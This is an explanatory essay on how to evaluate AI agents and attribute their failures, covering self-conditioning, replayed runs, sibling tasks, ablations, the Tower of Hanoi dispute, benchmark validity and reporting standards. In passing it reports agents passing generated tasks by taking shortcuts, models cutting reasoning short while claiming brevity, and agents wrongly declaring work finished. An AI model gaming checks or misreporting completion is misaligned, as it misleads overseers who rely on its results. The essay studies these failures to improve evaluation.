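An agent's success may fall over a long job because the transcript is long or because it contains the agent's own mistakes. In an ordinary run, length and mistakes increase together. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the two by writing the transcript history themselves.

The task is simple enough that a small model can do a single step almost perfectly. The model receives a list of common English words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word from the list and has to add its number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. An earlier mistake therefore doesn't automatically make later turns wrong, so a falling score means that individual steps have become less reliable rather than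 that errors have compounded.

Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format. They varied the share of wrong answers and compared accuracy at turn 100. The number of turns was the same in every condition, so any difference in accuracy came from the errors.

Even after a history with no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models were less affected by length, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect after an error-free history. But they too got worse as errors accumulated. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that models trained to continue a text tend to continue its mistakes.

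Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct results, or because they no longer saw their earlier reasoning and worked out each turn afresh. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The experiment gives strong evidence about the running-total task, but Peng and colleagues point out that it can't show how common or how large the effect is in agents doing open-ended work. Sinha and colleagues tried to estimate this by reading labelled failures from three agent benchmarks, and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop resembled self-conditioning. These figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment. An agent that still doesn't know how to do a step may repeat its mistake whatever its transcript contains.

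*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes other ways to change a history. Evaluators can replace it with harmless text of the same length, insert an error that never happened, or keep the words identical and change who appears to have written them. In one study the paper cites, models were 23 to 93 points more likely to explicitly point out a wrong claim when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a memory instead of their own earlier reasoning.

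Editing the transcript is harder when the agent's mistakes have also changed something outside it. In the phone-number example, the agent's decision to store numbers as integers appears in both the transcript and the code. If engineers correct only the transcript, the agent will read that the code stores text and then open a file that stores integers. To measure the mistake's full effect, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restarting from before it happened or correcting the transcript and the files together.

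### Replacing one step of a failed run

Failure attribution usually relies on a reader's judgement about which step was decisive. Evaluators can test that judgement by restoring the run to just before the step, replacing the action, and letting the agent continue. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) turned this test into a benchmark. Its agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in an online shop's simulated back office. A second model reads a failed run, names one step and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues from that point five times.

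The control replays the agent's original action from the same restored state and is also continued five times. An agent may succeed on a second try by luck, so if it would recover in 40% of restarts anyway, a useless repair would appear to work 40% of the time. Canale and Soulis subtract the control's success rate from that of the repaired runs. They also excluded failures from which agents often recovered unaided, leaving 62 with an average recovery rate of 3.5%. On these, the best of 13 models raised the success rate 51.3 percentage points above the control's, though the differences between models were too small to support a ranking.

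As with the phone numbers stored as integers, a repair can succeed at a step other than the one where the trouble began. The test identifies a point where the run could still be saved, which is useful for building a monitor, but preventing the mistake requires finding its origin.

Restoring a run exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a test environment in which tools failed at random, restored each one, and let a fixed program continue from it. They gave each restored copy the original run's random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random events. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the run's position in the random sequence, so the tools failed at different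 moments. Saving that position removed every difference.

This fault wouldn't invalidate a comparison between two runs that start from the same restored copy, but the comparison might not apply to the run the evaluators wanted to explain. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want evaluators to measure and report how often an unedited restored run matches the original. Checking only whether runs passed would have missed the fault, because the final outcome was the same in all 24 cases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such differences change what a language model does.

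### Whether the error recurs in other tasks

An explanation based on one failed run may describe an error the agent makes repeatedly or one specific to that task. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this by building sibling tasks, which keep the condition suspected of triggering the error and change the rest. Suppose an agent analyses a spreadsheet correctly but stops before saving the report. A sibling task might ask it to query a database and save the result in a different format.

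A language model proposes the explanation, builds the siblings, and judges whether the same error has recurred. An explanation gets a verdict only if at least three siblings have been tested. Huang and colleagues classify the error as agent behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of them, and as specific to the original task if it recurs in none. They treat anything in between as weak evidence.

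In their November 2026 results, 119 of 239 proposed explanations reached this stage:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| Recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, only about a fifth met the criterion for agent behaviour, and about half didn't recur at all. This is a reason to be cautious about explanations based on a single record, even when they sound convincing.

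The verdicts are also uncertain. An error counts as recurring in a sibling if it appears in any of the agent's three attempts. If an agent makes an error in 10% of runs where the trigger is present, the error would appear in none of the nine attempts across three siblings 39% of the time, and Huang and colleagues would wrongly call it specific to one task. An error that occurs in 30% of such runs would meet the criterion for agent behaviour about 73% of the time.

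Sibling tests are better at rejecting explanations than at confirming them. Even if the error recurs, the supposed trigger may not be its cause. Every sibling contains the trigger, so an agent that stops early on all kinds of work would produce the same result as one that stops early only when it has to save a file. Testing the trigger would require matched tasks without it.

An agent might also fail a generated task repeatedly because the task is flawed, rather than because the agent has a bad habit. Each candidate task had to pass with a reference solution and fail when the agent did nothing. A separate session of the model that built the tasks then reviewed the remaining candidates and rejected 638, most often because an agent could pass by taking a shortcut. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 of the accepted tasks by hand and found that six still had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous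 output format.

### Ablations on a deployment benchmark

Engineers often test an agent's components by ablation, removing one component and rerunning the benchmark. If success falls by ten points without the search tool, they might say that this result is enough to identify a mechanism and that no separate diagnostic test is needed.

An ablation is an intervention, and it can be a good one if nothing else changes. Peng and colleagues answer the objection by pointing out that an ablation measures what a component contributes within a fixed protocol. The ten-point drop is the effect of removing that tool from that agent, on those tasks and with that budget. It doesn't show what the agent failed to find without the tool, or whether the agent would lose as much with more time to read files.

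A component can also seem unimportant when another one provides much of the same benefit. For GPT-5 on SWE-Bench Pro's Python tasks, removing the edit location but keeping the execution context lowered success by only 2.4 points, a difference small enough to be chance. On bug fixes across the benchmarks, however, the location alone raised success by 13.9 points.

An ablation may also show no effect because few runs reach the point where the component matters. If engineers had removed a memory tool from an agent like Gemini 2.5 Flash in the simulated network, the score might hardly have changed, since most of its initial runs never found the value that the tool would have stored. To determine whether the tool was useless or the agent rarely had a chance to use it, they would also need to report how many runs found such a value.

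Some ablations change several things at once. When Jin and colleagues had the scaffold summarise the older part of the transcript, GPT-5.5 fixed fewer bugs. The summaries may have left out facts the agent needed, or their wording may have misled it. To test for missing facts, engineers could restore the omitted details after each summary and compare this with adding irrelevant text of the same length. Running that experiment on the same bugs with the same grader could help show why summarising does harm, as well as how much.

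## What diagnostic benchmarks do not support

A controlled comparison can show that changing one condition changes how often an agent succeeds, but researchers may still misidentify why. Even a correct diagnosis describes the agent under test conditions, which may differ a lot from those in deployment.

The best-known dispute over a diagnosis began in June 2025 and concerned language models working without tools. Both sides made mistakes that designers of agent benchmarks could easily repeat.

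### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) examines how harder problems affect reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before they answer. Mathematics benchmarks were poorly suited to this because models may have seen the answers in training and nobody can raise the difficulty in small, known steps.

They used four puzzles instead. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The rules are the same for any number of disks, but the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of coloured pieces. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent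 is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move.

Models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that size they wrote shorter intermediate reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked reasoning ability that generalises beyond a threshold of complexity. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, drew a stronger conclusion in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in *Communications of the ACM*.

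The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which the model Claude Opus wrote. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said it was a joke full of errors. But it correctly identified a serious flaw in the benchmark, which had counted models as failing when they didn't solve River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Those puzzles have no solution.

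Its point about output limits was weaker. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a 64,000-token limit has room for the full list of moves for at most 12 or 13 disks. Most models failed before 9 disks, though the 255 moves for 8 disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen replied that models sometimes stopped early, and that some had written that they were doing so to keep the answer short.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. The Decoder reports that Lawrence Chan of METR similarly argued that a model that can't write out more than 32,000 moves without an error can write a script that produces them immediately. Chan saw no reason to judge the model without the tools it normally has.

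In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. They pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. They defended the ban on tools by comparing it to an exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already has the answer and wants to know what the student understands.

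### What the replications left standing

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each size. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long. The model still failed consistently at about eight disks and above, which is good evidence that output length is not the main explanation.

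On River Crossing, by contrast, the model solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four when the researchers used only solvable cases. It struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the original "threshold" on this puzzle resulted partly from how the puzzles had been set up.

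Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) found in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* that a model's performance on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed just as early when an interface carried out each move and showed it the resulting position. They were testing whether the failures came from losing track of the disks, which had seemed another likely cause.

The sudden drop in accuracy is weak evidence about reasoning, because compounding errors also produce one. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and almost no ten-disk puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the method to nine puzzles and to models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They treat an abrupt drop as a sign that a model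 relies on pattern matching, but the formula they give for compounding errors predicts an abrupt drop even if the chance of getting each move right stays constant.

A constant error rate per move doesn't fit Apple's data either. If the first error comes at move 40 on average, the error rate is about 2.5% per move, and a model with that rate would solve only about 46% of five-disk puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also made its first error earlier with 12 disks than with 10. It apparently became less reliable per move as the puzzle grew, which is a narrower finding than a collapse of reasoning.

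*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) measured error rates on individual moves. The prompt included the solution strategy, which removed the need to plan, and asked for one move at a time. On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move with up to 12 disks. On Checkers Jumping, most moves produced almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, and these hard moves differed from one model to another. The two puzzles have similar curves of accuracy against puzzle size, even though their errors follow different patterns and need different remedies. A majority vote over several attempts helps with scattered errors but not with a move that the model usually gets wrong.

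One result about 2025 models held up through the dispute. Without tools, they made mistakes in long, simple procedures well before they ran out of output tokens, even when they were given the procedure. Nobody showed that these mistakes reflected a fundamental limit.

Later models can do far more with help. In Pushkin and Abbé's experiments, GPT-5.2 solved Checkers Jumping with 17 pieces on each side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs when it had the strategy in its prompt and a scaffold that made it look several moves ahead. The models in Apple's study had failed at about four pieces a side, or 24 moves. No published results on these puzzles appear to cover the models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a benchmark of simulated scientific work, where a strong recent model solved most of the short tasks but only 8 of 14 eight-stage campaigns. A scripted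 solver completed 13 of the campaigns.

### Whether a test measures the ability it names

The two sides agreed on most of the scores but disagreed about whether writing out 255 moves measures reasoning, which is a question of construct validity. For many benchmarks, construct validity has not been established. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) summarises a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues. More than half used a contested definition of the concept they tested or gave none. For slightly under half, the developers offered neither an argument nor evidence that the test measured the concept. Some of those tests may still be valid, but readers have no grounds to assume so.

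One way to check whether a benchmark measures reasoning is to compare it with other benchmarks. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models in a similar order, and their rankings should agree less with those from tests of other abilities. Social scientists call these two conditions convergent and discriminant validity.

In September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues applied the idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as knowledge, reasoning, bias or refusal, and calculated how closely the model rankings agreed for each pair of benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models' scores were too similar to rank and four whose rankings depended on how the models formatted their answers, which left 48.

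Tests of the same safety concept often disagreed, and for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, agreement between two tests was frequently close to zero or negative. By contrast, models that ranked high on reasoning tests ranked high on knowledge tests about as consistently as on other reasoning tests, so the scores were weak evidence that reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities.

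Desai, Truong and colleagues estimated the effects of score format and concept together. They found that sharing a score format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. The biggest difference was between benchmarks that use a language model as the judge and all the others.

They also found individual tests whose names didn't seem to match what they measured. One question in BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't separate them. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy agreed better with their rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. A higher BBQ score may therefore mean only that a model reads more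 carefully, not that it is less biased.

Agreement between rankings is limited evidence of what tests measure. A general difference in ability between strong and weak models could make all capability tests agree, whatever each one measures, and Desai, Truong and colleagues didn't remove that effect. Bias may also have several unrelated parts, in which case two valid tests of it could disagree. All the benchmarks were single-turn tests rather than tests of agents working over many steps. Still, nothing suggests that agent benchmarks are immune, and the method would be easy to apply to them. Evaluators with two tests of agent memory could check whether both rank the same agents in the same order.

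A second method is to analyze the results within one benchmark. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues examined results for 81 models on 398 requests from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. If a single tendency to refuse explained the results, one number per model, together with the properties of each request, should predict which requests that model refuses. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. Their predictions were clearly better with three numbers per model (for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer text and requests for copyrighted material) than with any version that used one number. Two models with the same HarmBench score may therefore refuse quite different requests.

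### Passing without the mechanism

Kalaitzidis requires a test of a mechanism to separate systems that have the mechanism from systems that don't, and neither version of the Tower of Hanoi test does this. When the test asks for a list of moves, a model that understands the procedure perfectly can fail by getting one of 255 moves wrong. When it asks for code, a model can pass by reproducing a memorised textbook program, as Apple's researchers themselves pointed out.

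*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes questions about circuits that get harder as the circuits get deeper. Two leading models answered all ten shallow questions correctly when they could write and run code. These perfect scores alone do not show that running code helped, because a model might work out a shallow circuit unaided. To test whether it did, evaluators need to compare each model's score with its score when the tool is removed.

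The researchers ran that comparison on the deeper circuits, where both models' accuracy collapsed without the tool. Passing a deep question is therefore much better evidence that the tool helped than passing a shallow one. But it doesn't establish everything people mean by skill with tools. The model had one suitable tool and a question that plainly called for calculation. An agent that never checks a tool's output for errors, or that picks badly among twenty tools, could get the same score.

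A pass on a memory test doesn't show that an agent used its memory unless evaluators rule out other ways to pass. Suppose an agent learns a password early in a job and has to enter it an hour later. It could remember the password, but it could also search for it again or read it in a transcript that the scaffold has kept in full. To test memory, evaluators would have to block the second search and remove the password from the transcript, then confirm that an agent with its memory store switched off fails.

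Taken literally, the requirement is too strict, because some conceivable system, such as an enormous table of stored answers, could pass almost any test without the mechanism. Evaluators can realistically rule out only the alternatives that might occur in practice, as CLEVR's designers did by testing models that couldn't see the pictures. Kalaitzidis accepts that the approach should be judged by whether it predicts behaviour in new conditions better than ordinary benchmarks do. The paper supports the approach with an audit of one research proposal but doesn't make that comparison.

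### Why good parts don't guarantee a good agent

Suppose an agent takes ten valid component tests, of memory, search, planning and so on, and succeeds in all 30 runs of each. If a job consisted of exactly those ten parts, and the parts didn't affect one another, this would be strong evidence that the agent could do the job. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on the whole job would succeed in all 300 runs only about 4% of the time.

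The assumption about the job is the weak point. Earlier work can make later parts harder, as the chains of bug fixes showed. The list of ten may also be incomplete. In the phone-number example, the agent might have to ask whether foreign numbers need a country code, or notice that a colleague is editing the same file. A component test also usually specifies which ability the agent needs, so an agent that retrieves the right memory whenever a test prompts it to may not think of looking unprompted.

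Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make a related argument about alignment (whether a system behaves as people intend). They express a deployed system's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S the scaffold and C the context, including users and the oversight they provide. Tests of the model alone can't determine the system's behaviour unless the scaffold and context stay fixed or make no difference.

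Their example is a model that advises doctors at two hospitals. One hospital passes each question straight to the model, while the other adds a scaffold that makes the model first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. When a doctor asks about a drug interaction, the first system answers right away and the second waits until it has this information. Testing the model alone gives both hospitals the same result.

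They also ran an experiment with three models and four scaffolds, in which trained readers scored 180 conversations without knowing which scaffold had produced each one. One measure, scored from 0 to 2, was how much the system helped users check its answers. A scaffold designed for this purpose raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00, but GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every scaffold. An evaluator who tested that scaffold on only one of these models and assumed it would have the same effect on the other would have been badly wrong.

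The position has drawn several objections, and Vishwarupe and colleagues answer four:

- Only tests of models are cheap and uniform enough to compare developers. They agree that comparison matters, and propose testing every model inside the same fixed set of scaffolds.
- Companies already measure their deployed systems, through usage data and trials on customers. They reply that such figures show whether the company is meeting its own goals, which may not include helping users to catch mistakes.
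- Their audit of existing benchmarks was too small. They extended it from 11 benchmarks to 16, and still found none that scored whether a system helps its users to verify answers.
- Their scoring criteria came from research on how people interact with computers, and so favoured their conclusion. They concede that other criteria would give a different audit.

The last objection has some force against the audit, but not against the argument about M, S and C. That argument proves that results for a model can't establish how a system will behave, but those results may still be informative. GPT-4o's score hardly changed across four scaffolds, so for that model and that measure, a test with one scaffold would have accurately predicted its scores with the other three. But evaluators can only learn this by varying the scaffold.

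The same reasoning applies to success as well as alignment. A component test uses a fixed scaffold and context that its designers chose, and a company that deploys the agent will change both.

### What isolation costs

Diagnostic benchmarks isolate one factor by removing others, and some of those may cause agents to fail in use. An agent that starts each part of a task from clean code never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. A test that asks a clear question doesn't measure how the agent handles a customer who describes the problem badly. If an agent fails only when a long transcript, a vague request and a tight budget occur together, three tests that each vary one of them may not detect the failure.

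Isolation can also create failures that wouldn't occur in use. Pushkin and Abbé found that GPT-5.2 usually got certain moves in Checkers Jumping wrong when it had to start from them, but often got them right when it started a few moves earlier and reached the same position on its own. A test of single moves would have overstated the model's difficulty with them in continuous work. Banning tools had a similar effect in the Apple study. The study measured unaided execution, but an agent with a code interpreter would rarely need to write out a thousand moves by hand.

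Isolated tests also do not measure how often a problem arises in deployment. Suppose a controlled experiment shows that contradictory instructions lower an agent's success rate by 30 percentage points. If 5% of a company's jobs contain contradictory instructions, eliminating the problem would raise the overall success rate by only 1.5 points. The effect is real and large, but the company would do better to work on something else. It would need records of its own jobs to learn how common the problem is, because the experimenters chose how many of their runs contained contradictory instructions.

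Evaluators can recover some of what an isolated test leaves out by repairing the suspected cause of a failure and rerunning the deployment benchmark. A rise in the success rate would show that the cause matters in the full task, at least for the model they tested. The same repair may not help other models, since the hint that helped Gemini 2.5 Flash harmed its successor. If the rate doesn't change, the diagnosis may still be right about the controlled test. Another fault may be stopping the same runs, or the condition may be too rare in the benchmark for the repair to change the rate noticeably.

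## How an evaluation report should separate the two kinds of claim

Evaluation reports often give a success rate and an explanation of the failures in the same paragraph. Readers may assume both are equally well supported, even when the evaluators measured the rate and only guessed at the explanation. A good report puts the two kinds of claim in separate parts and gives the evidence for each.

### The ladder of evidence

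Peng and colleagues rank evidence about agents by how strong a claim it can support. A success rate shows how an agent did under one set of conditions, and labels or partial scores show where its runs failed. Comparing the success rate with a prediction from separately tested stages shows whether the agent does worse on the whole job than on its parts. A targeted intervention tests whether a suspected cause affects the result. Replication with other tasks, agents and budgets shows how widely a finding applies.

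The table applies this ranking to invented results for the phone-number change.

| Evidence | A sentence it supports | A sentence it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | The agent finished the change in 10 of 100 runs with this scaffold and budget. | The agent fails because it loses track of long jobs. |
| Located failures | Of the 90 failed runs, 40 stopped at the interface. | The agent is bad at writing interfaces. |
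| Matched prediction | The agent finishes the whole change a quarter as often as its results on the separate parts predict. | The growing transcript confuses the agent. |
| Targeted intervention | Correcting the agent's storage code raised its success on the interface from 40% to 80%. | Faulty earlier code is the main reason agents fail at long jobs. |
| Replication | The same correction helped three models on 30 projects in November 2026. | The correction will help the next model. |

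In this example, it would be wrong to call the agent bad at interfaces, because the intervention shows that it does well at them when the storage code is correct. A team with strong evidence about a cause still has to report the success rate and the cost, because the experiment doesn't measure how often the agent finishes the job.

Peng and colleagues also argue that nobody should claim a mechanism for failure on long tasks without reporting a matched prediction and the resulting horizon residual. This is reasonable for the claim that length itself does harm, because error compounding is the obvious rival explanation, but it is too strict as a general rule. The protocol hint in the simulated network revealed an obstacle without any such prediction. In the chains of bug fixes, GPT-5.5's better-estimated residual was close to zero, although the agent did much worse on later bugs when it built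 on its own code. An evaluator who required a positive residual would have missed that harm.

### What the eight steps cost

Peng and colleagues also propose an eight-step protocol for testing coding and command-line agents. They don't price the steps, so the costs below are rough estimates for a small team with a single four-stage task. In this example, the agent passes each stage 80% of the time when it starts at that stage, and the whole task 10% of the time. A whole-task run costs $2, close to the $1.84 average that Kapoor and colleagues paid over 21,730 runs, and a single-stage run costs $0.50.

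| Step | What the team does | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pre-register | Declares the stages, pass conditions, tools, grader and recovery rules before testing | A day of writing |
| 2. Define checkpoints | Saves the files, visible history and instructions for the start of each stage | Several days of engineering |
| 3. Match budgets | Records tokens, time and retries, and tests the stages under two budget rules | $80 for the second rule |
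| 4. Audit local performance | Runs each stage 40 times and reports the counts and uncertainty | $80 |
| 5. Choose a prediction method | Multiplies the stage rates, or builds a simulation if the task has branches or retries | Almost nothing, or weeks for a simulation |
| 6. Run and intervene | Runs the whole task 120 times, then tests a suspected cause | $240, plus $25 to $800 for the test |
| 7. Test sensitivity | Repeats the stage runs with another reasonable division of the task | $80 and new checkpoints |
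| 8. Audit the benchmark | Reports how it chose tasks, what it excluded and whether answers could have leaked | A day or two of reading |

Step 3 has two budget rules because four separate starts can give the agent more resources than one long run. One rule gives each stage the same fixed budget, and the other splits the budget of a single whole-task run among the stages.

The numbers of runs come from the variance formula for the residual. Running the whole task and each stage 100 times would cost $400. Successes on the whole task are rare and cause most of the uncertainty, so the team should spend most of its money on whole-task runs. Running the whole task 120 times and each stage 40 times gives an equally narrow interval for $320.

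The cost of testing an intervention depends on what the team measures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in whole-task success from 10% to 20%, the team needs about 200 runs with the change and 200 without, which cost $800. If the suspected cause should affect one stage, measuring that stage is much cheaper. Detecting a rise from 40% to 80% in success at the interface stage takes about 25 runs in each condition, which cost $25 in total.

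A small team can therefore afford most of the protocol if it works on code with good tests and picks tasks with a single path through the stages. Its main expense is engineers' time for the checkpoints. Testing 20 tasks instead of one takes 20 times as many sets of checkpoints, but it need not take 20 times as many runs, because the team can divide the runs among the tasks. Long tasks with expensive models can cost far more than $2 a run. A team that can afford only the first, third and eighth steps can still publish a sound success rate and report where runs stopped.

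### The two parts of the report

The deployment part says what the agent achieved and doesn't explain its failures. It should give:

- the decision the result should inform, such as whether to let the agent change customer records unsupervised
- the system, with exact versions of the model and scaffold, the prompts, tools and settings, and the dates of the runs
- the tasks, how the evaluators chose them, and what kinds of work they leave out
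- the budget, and how many runs reached a limit
- the grader checks, with the number of wrong verdicts and shortcuts found
- the number of tasks, attempts per task and passes, with an interval for the success rate
- the cost per run and per successful run.

Mansouri and Arai recommend that a report state what action its score is meant to support, what share of cases the evidence settles, and what it would cost to settle the rest. They tested their approach on chemistry, materials and image data, so how well it works for agents is unknown. Cost per success also matters. An agent that costs $2 a run and succeeds 10% of the time costs $20 per success on average, and someone still has to work out which runs succeeded.

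The diagnostic part covers each explanation that the evaluators tested. It should give:

- the hypothesis and its main rival
- the contrast, meaning the one condition that differs, and the control
- what the evaluators fixed beforehand, including the outcome measure, the number of runs and the analysis, and anything they changed later
- the exposure in each condition, meaning how many runs reached the point where the ability under test could first matter
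- the runs they excluded from each condition, with reasons, and whether counting those runs would change the result
- the models, tasks and dates that the result covers
- any other interventions they tried, including those that had no effect.

These entries can be short. For the hint experiment, the entry on excluded runs could read, "Software errors ended five placebo runs, and counting all five as successes would not change the conclusion."

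### Three conclusions reworded

Evaluators can include untested explanations if they label them as such. Three published conclusions show how little the wording may need to change.

Jin and colleagues conclude that agents' accumulated changes caused about half of their failures on later bugs. Their comparison is better evidence than most, but some of those failures may be due to chance. It supports this version:

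Agents fixed fewer bugs when they built on their own earlier fixes than when they built on the official ones. Starting from the official code, they solved 48% of the later bugs that they failed to solve when building on their own fixes. An unknown part of that 48% is due to chance.

The new wording still says that inherited code does harm, which the comparison supports, but no longer says how many failures it caused.

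In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues conclude that judging completion was the agents' main problem. Their count of how failed runs ended supports this version:

In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent stopped because it declared the work finished. Agents may fail because they judge completion badly, or because they can't repair the faults they overlook.

The evaluators could distinguish between these explanations by restarting the 102 runs from the point where the agent stopped and telling it that the software doesn't work yet. If most of the runs then succeeded, but few did when the agent got a neutral message instead, the original conclusion would be well supported.

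The last example comes from a test of single answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) includes an analysis of a simple deduction task, with questions such as what Emily is afraid of if Emily is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. The researchers grouped about a thousand questions by how different models did on them. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" into another. They write that this "demonstrates" that models' tendency to pick certain animals partly explains their scores. A more careful version would be:

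The set of models that answered a question correctly depended partly on which animal was the answer, so the task measures something besides deduction, possibly the models' preferences for certain animals.

The data strongly support the first sentence. To test the second, the researchers could swap the animals' names throughout each question and see whether the pattern of right answers followed the names.

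### How reporting stands in 2026

Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon trying to find out why two reports gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. The reports had used different scaffolds, and one scaffold had since changed but kept its name, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite. This led to their audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, published in May 2026.

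One study scored twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks on five kinds of information: the exact benchmark and grader, the scaffold, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. Each counted as absent (0), partial (0.5) or disclosed (1). The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, and the four papers on static question sets averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers reported what its runs cost. None fully identified the software environment either, because a name doesn't count if the publisher can later attach it to different contents. The original SWE-bench paper scored 0.20. The AgentBench paper scored highest among the agent papers, at 0.70, partly because it reports how many runs ended in each way.

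The audit is a pilot in which one auditor reviewed twelve papers. It covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much companies and researchers disclose when they report new results on them. The five fields measure only disclosure, not whether a paper separates outcomes from causes, so a paper could score 1.0 and still present a guess about causes as a finding.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi handle this well in their report. They suggest why the agent papers score lower, and then write, "We are speculating about the mechanism". One suggestion is that the scaffold field, which doesn't apply to static tests, lowers the agent average. Their published scores count against this, because the agent average is slightly lower without that field, at 0.36. Readers can check the suggestion only because the paper gives the score for every field.

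The paper that analysed the deduction task argues for the same openness about benchmark results. It mainly proposes that evaluators publish each question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score in a standard format. To show this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

Agent benchmarks would also benefit from publishing the result of every attempt. If Jin and colleagues did this for every bug, anyone could calculate a prediction within each chain for all seven models and find out why the count of failures disagrees with the success rates. Such data wouldn't replace experiments, because they cover only the conditions the evaluators chose to run.

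Official guidance covers deployment claims better than diagnostic claims. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of voluntary practices for evaluating language models and agents, with sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, and no final version appears to have come out by early December.

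According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the NIST draft says that evaluators should analyse uncertainty, consider publishing results for each item, and qualify their claims. It also describes releasing run records as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want the draft to go further and warn against presenting a single run as proof of reliable ability. They discuss qualifying claims about how far a score can be trusted in use, but not claims about why agents fail.

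The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes nine national governments and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), does not cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for agents.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian government department ISED, is the closest to a template for the deployment part. It says evaluators should at a minimum state the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the system and its settings, and the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty. It says they should also disclose conflicts of interest, which matter for both parts when a developer tests its own model.

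### Cost, single numbers and secrecy

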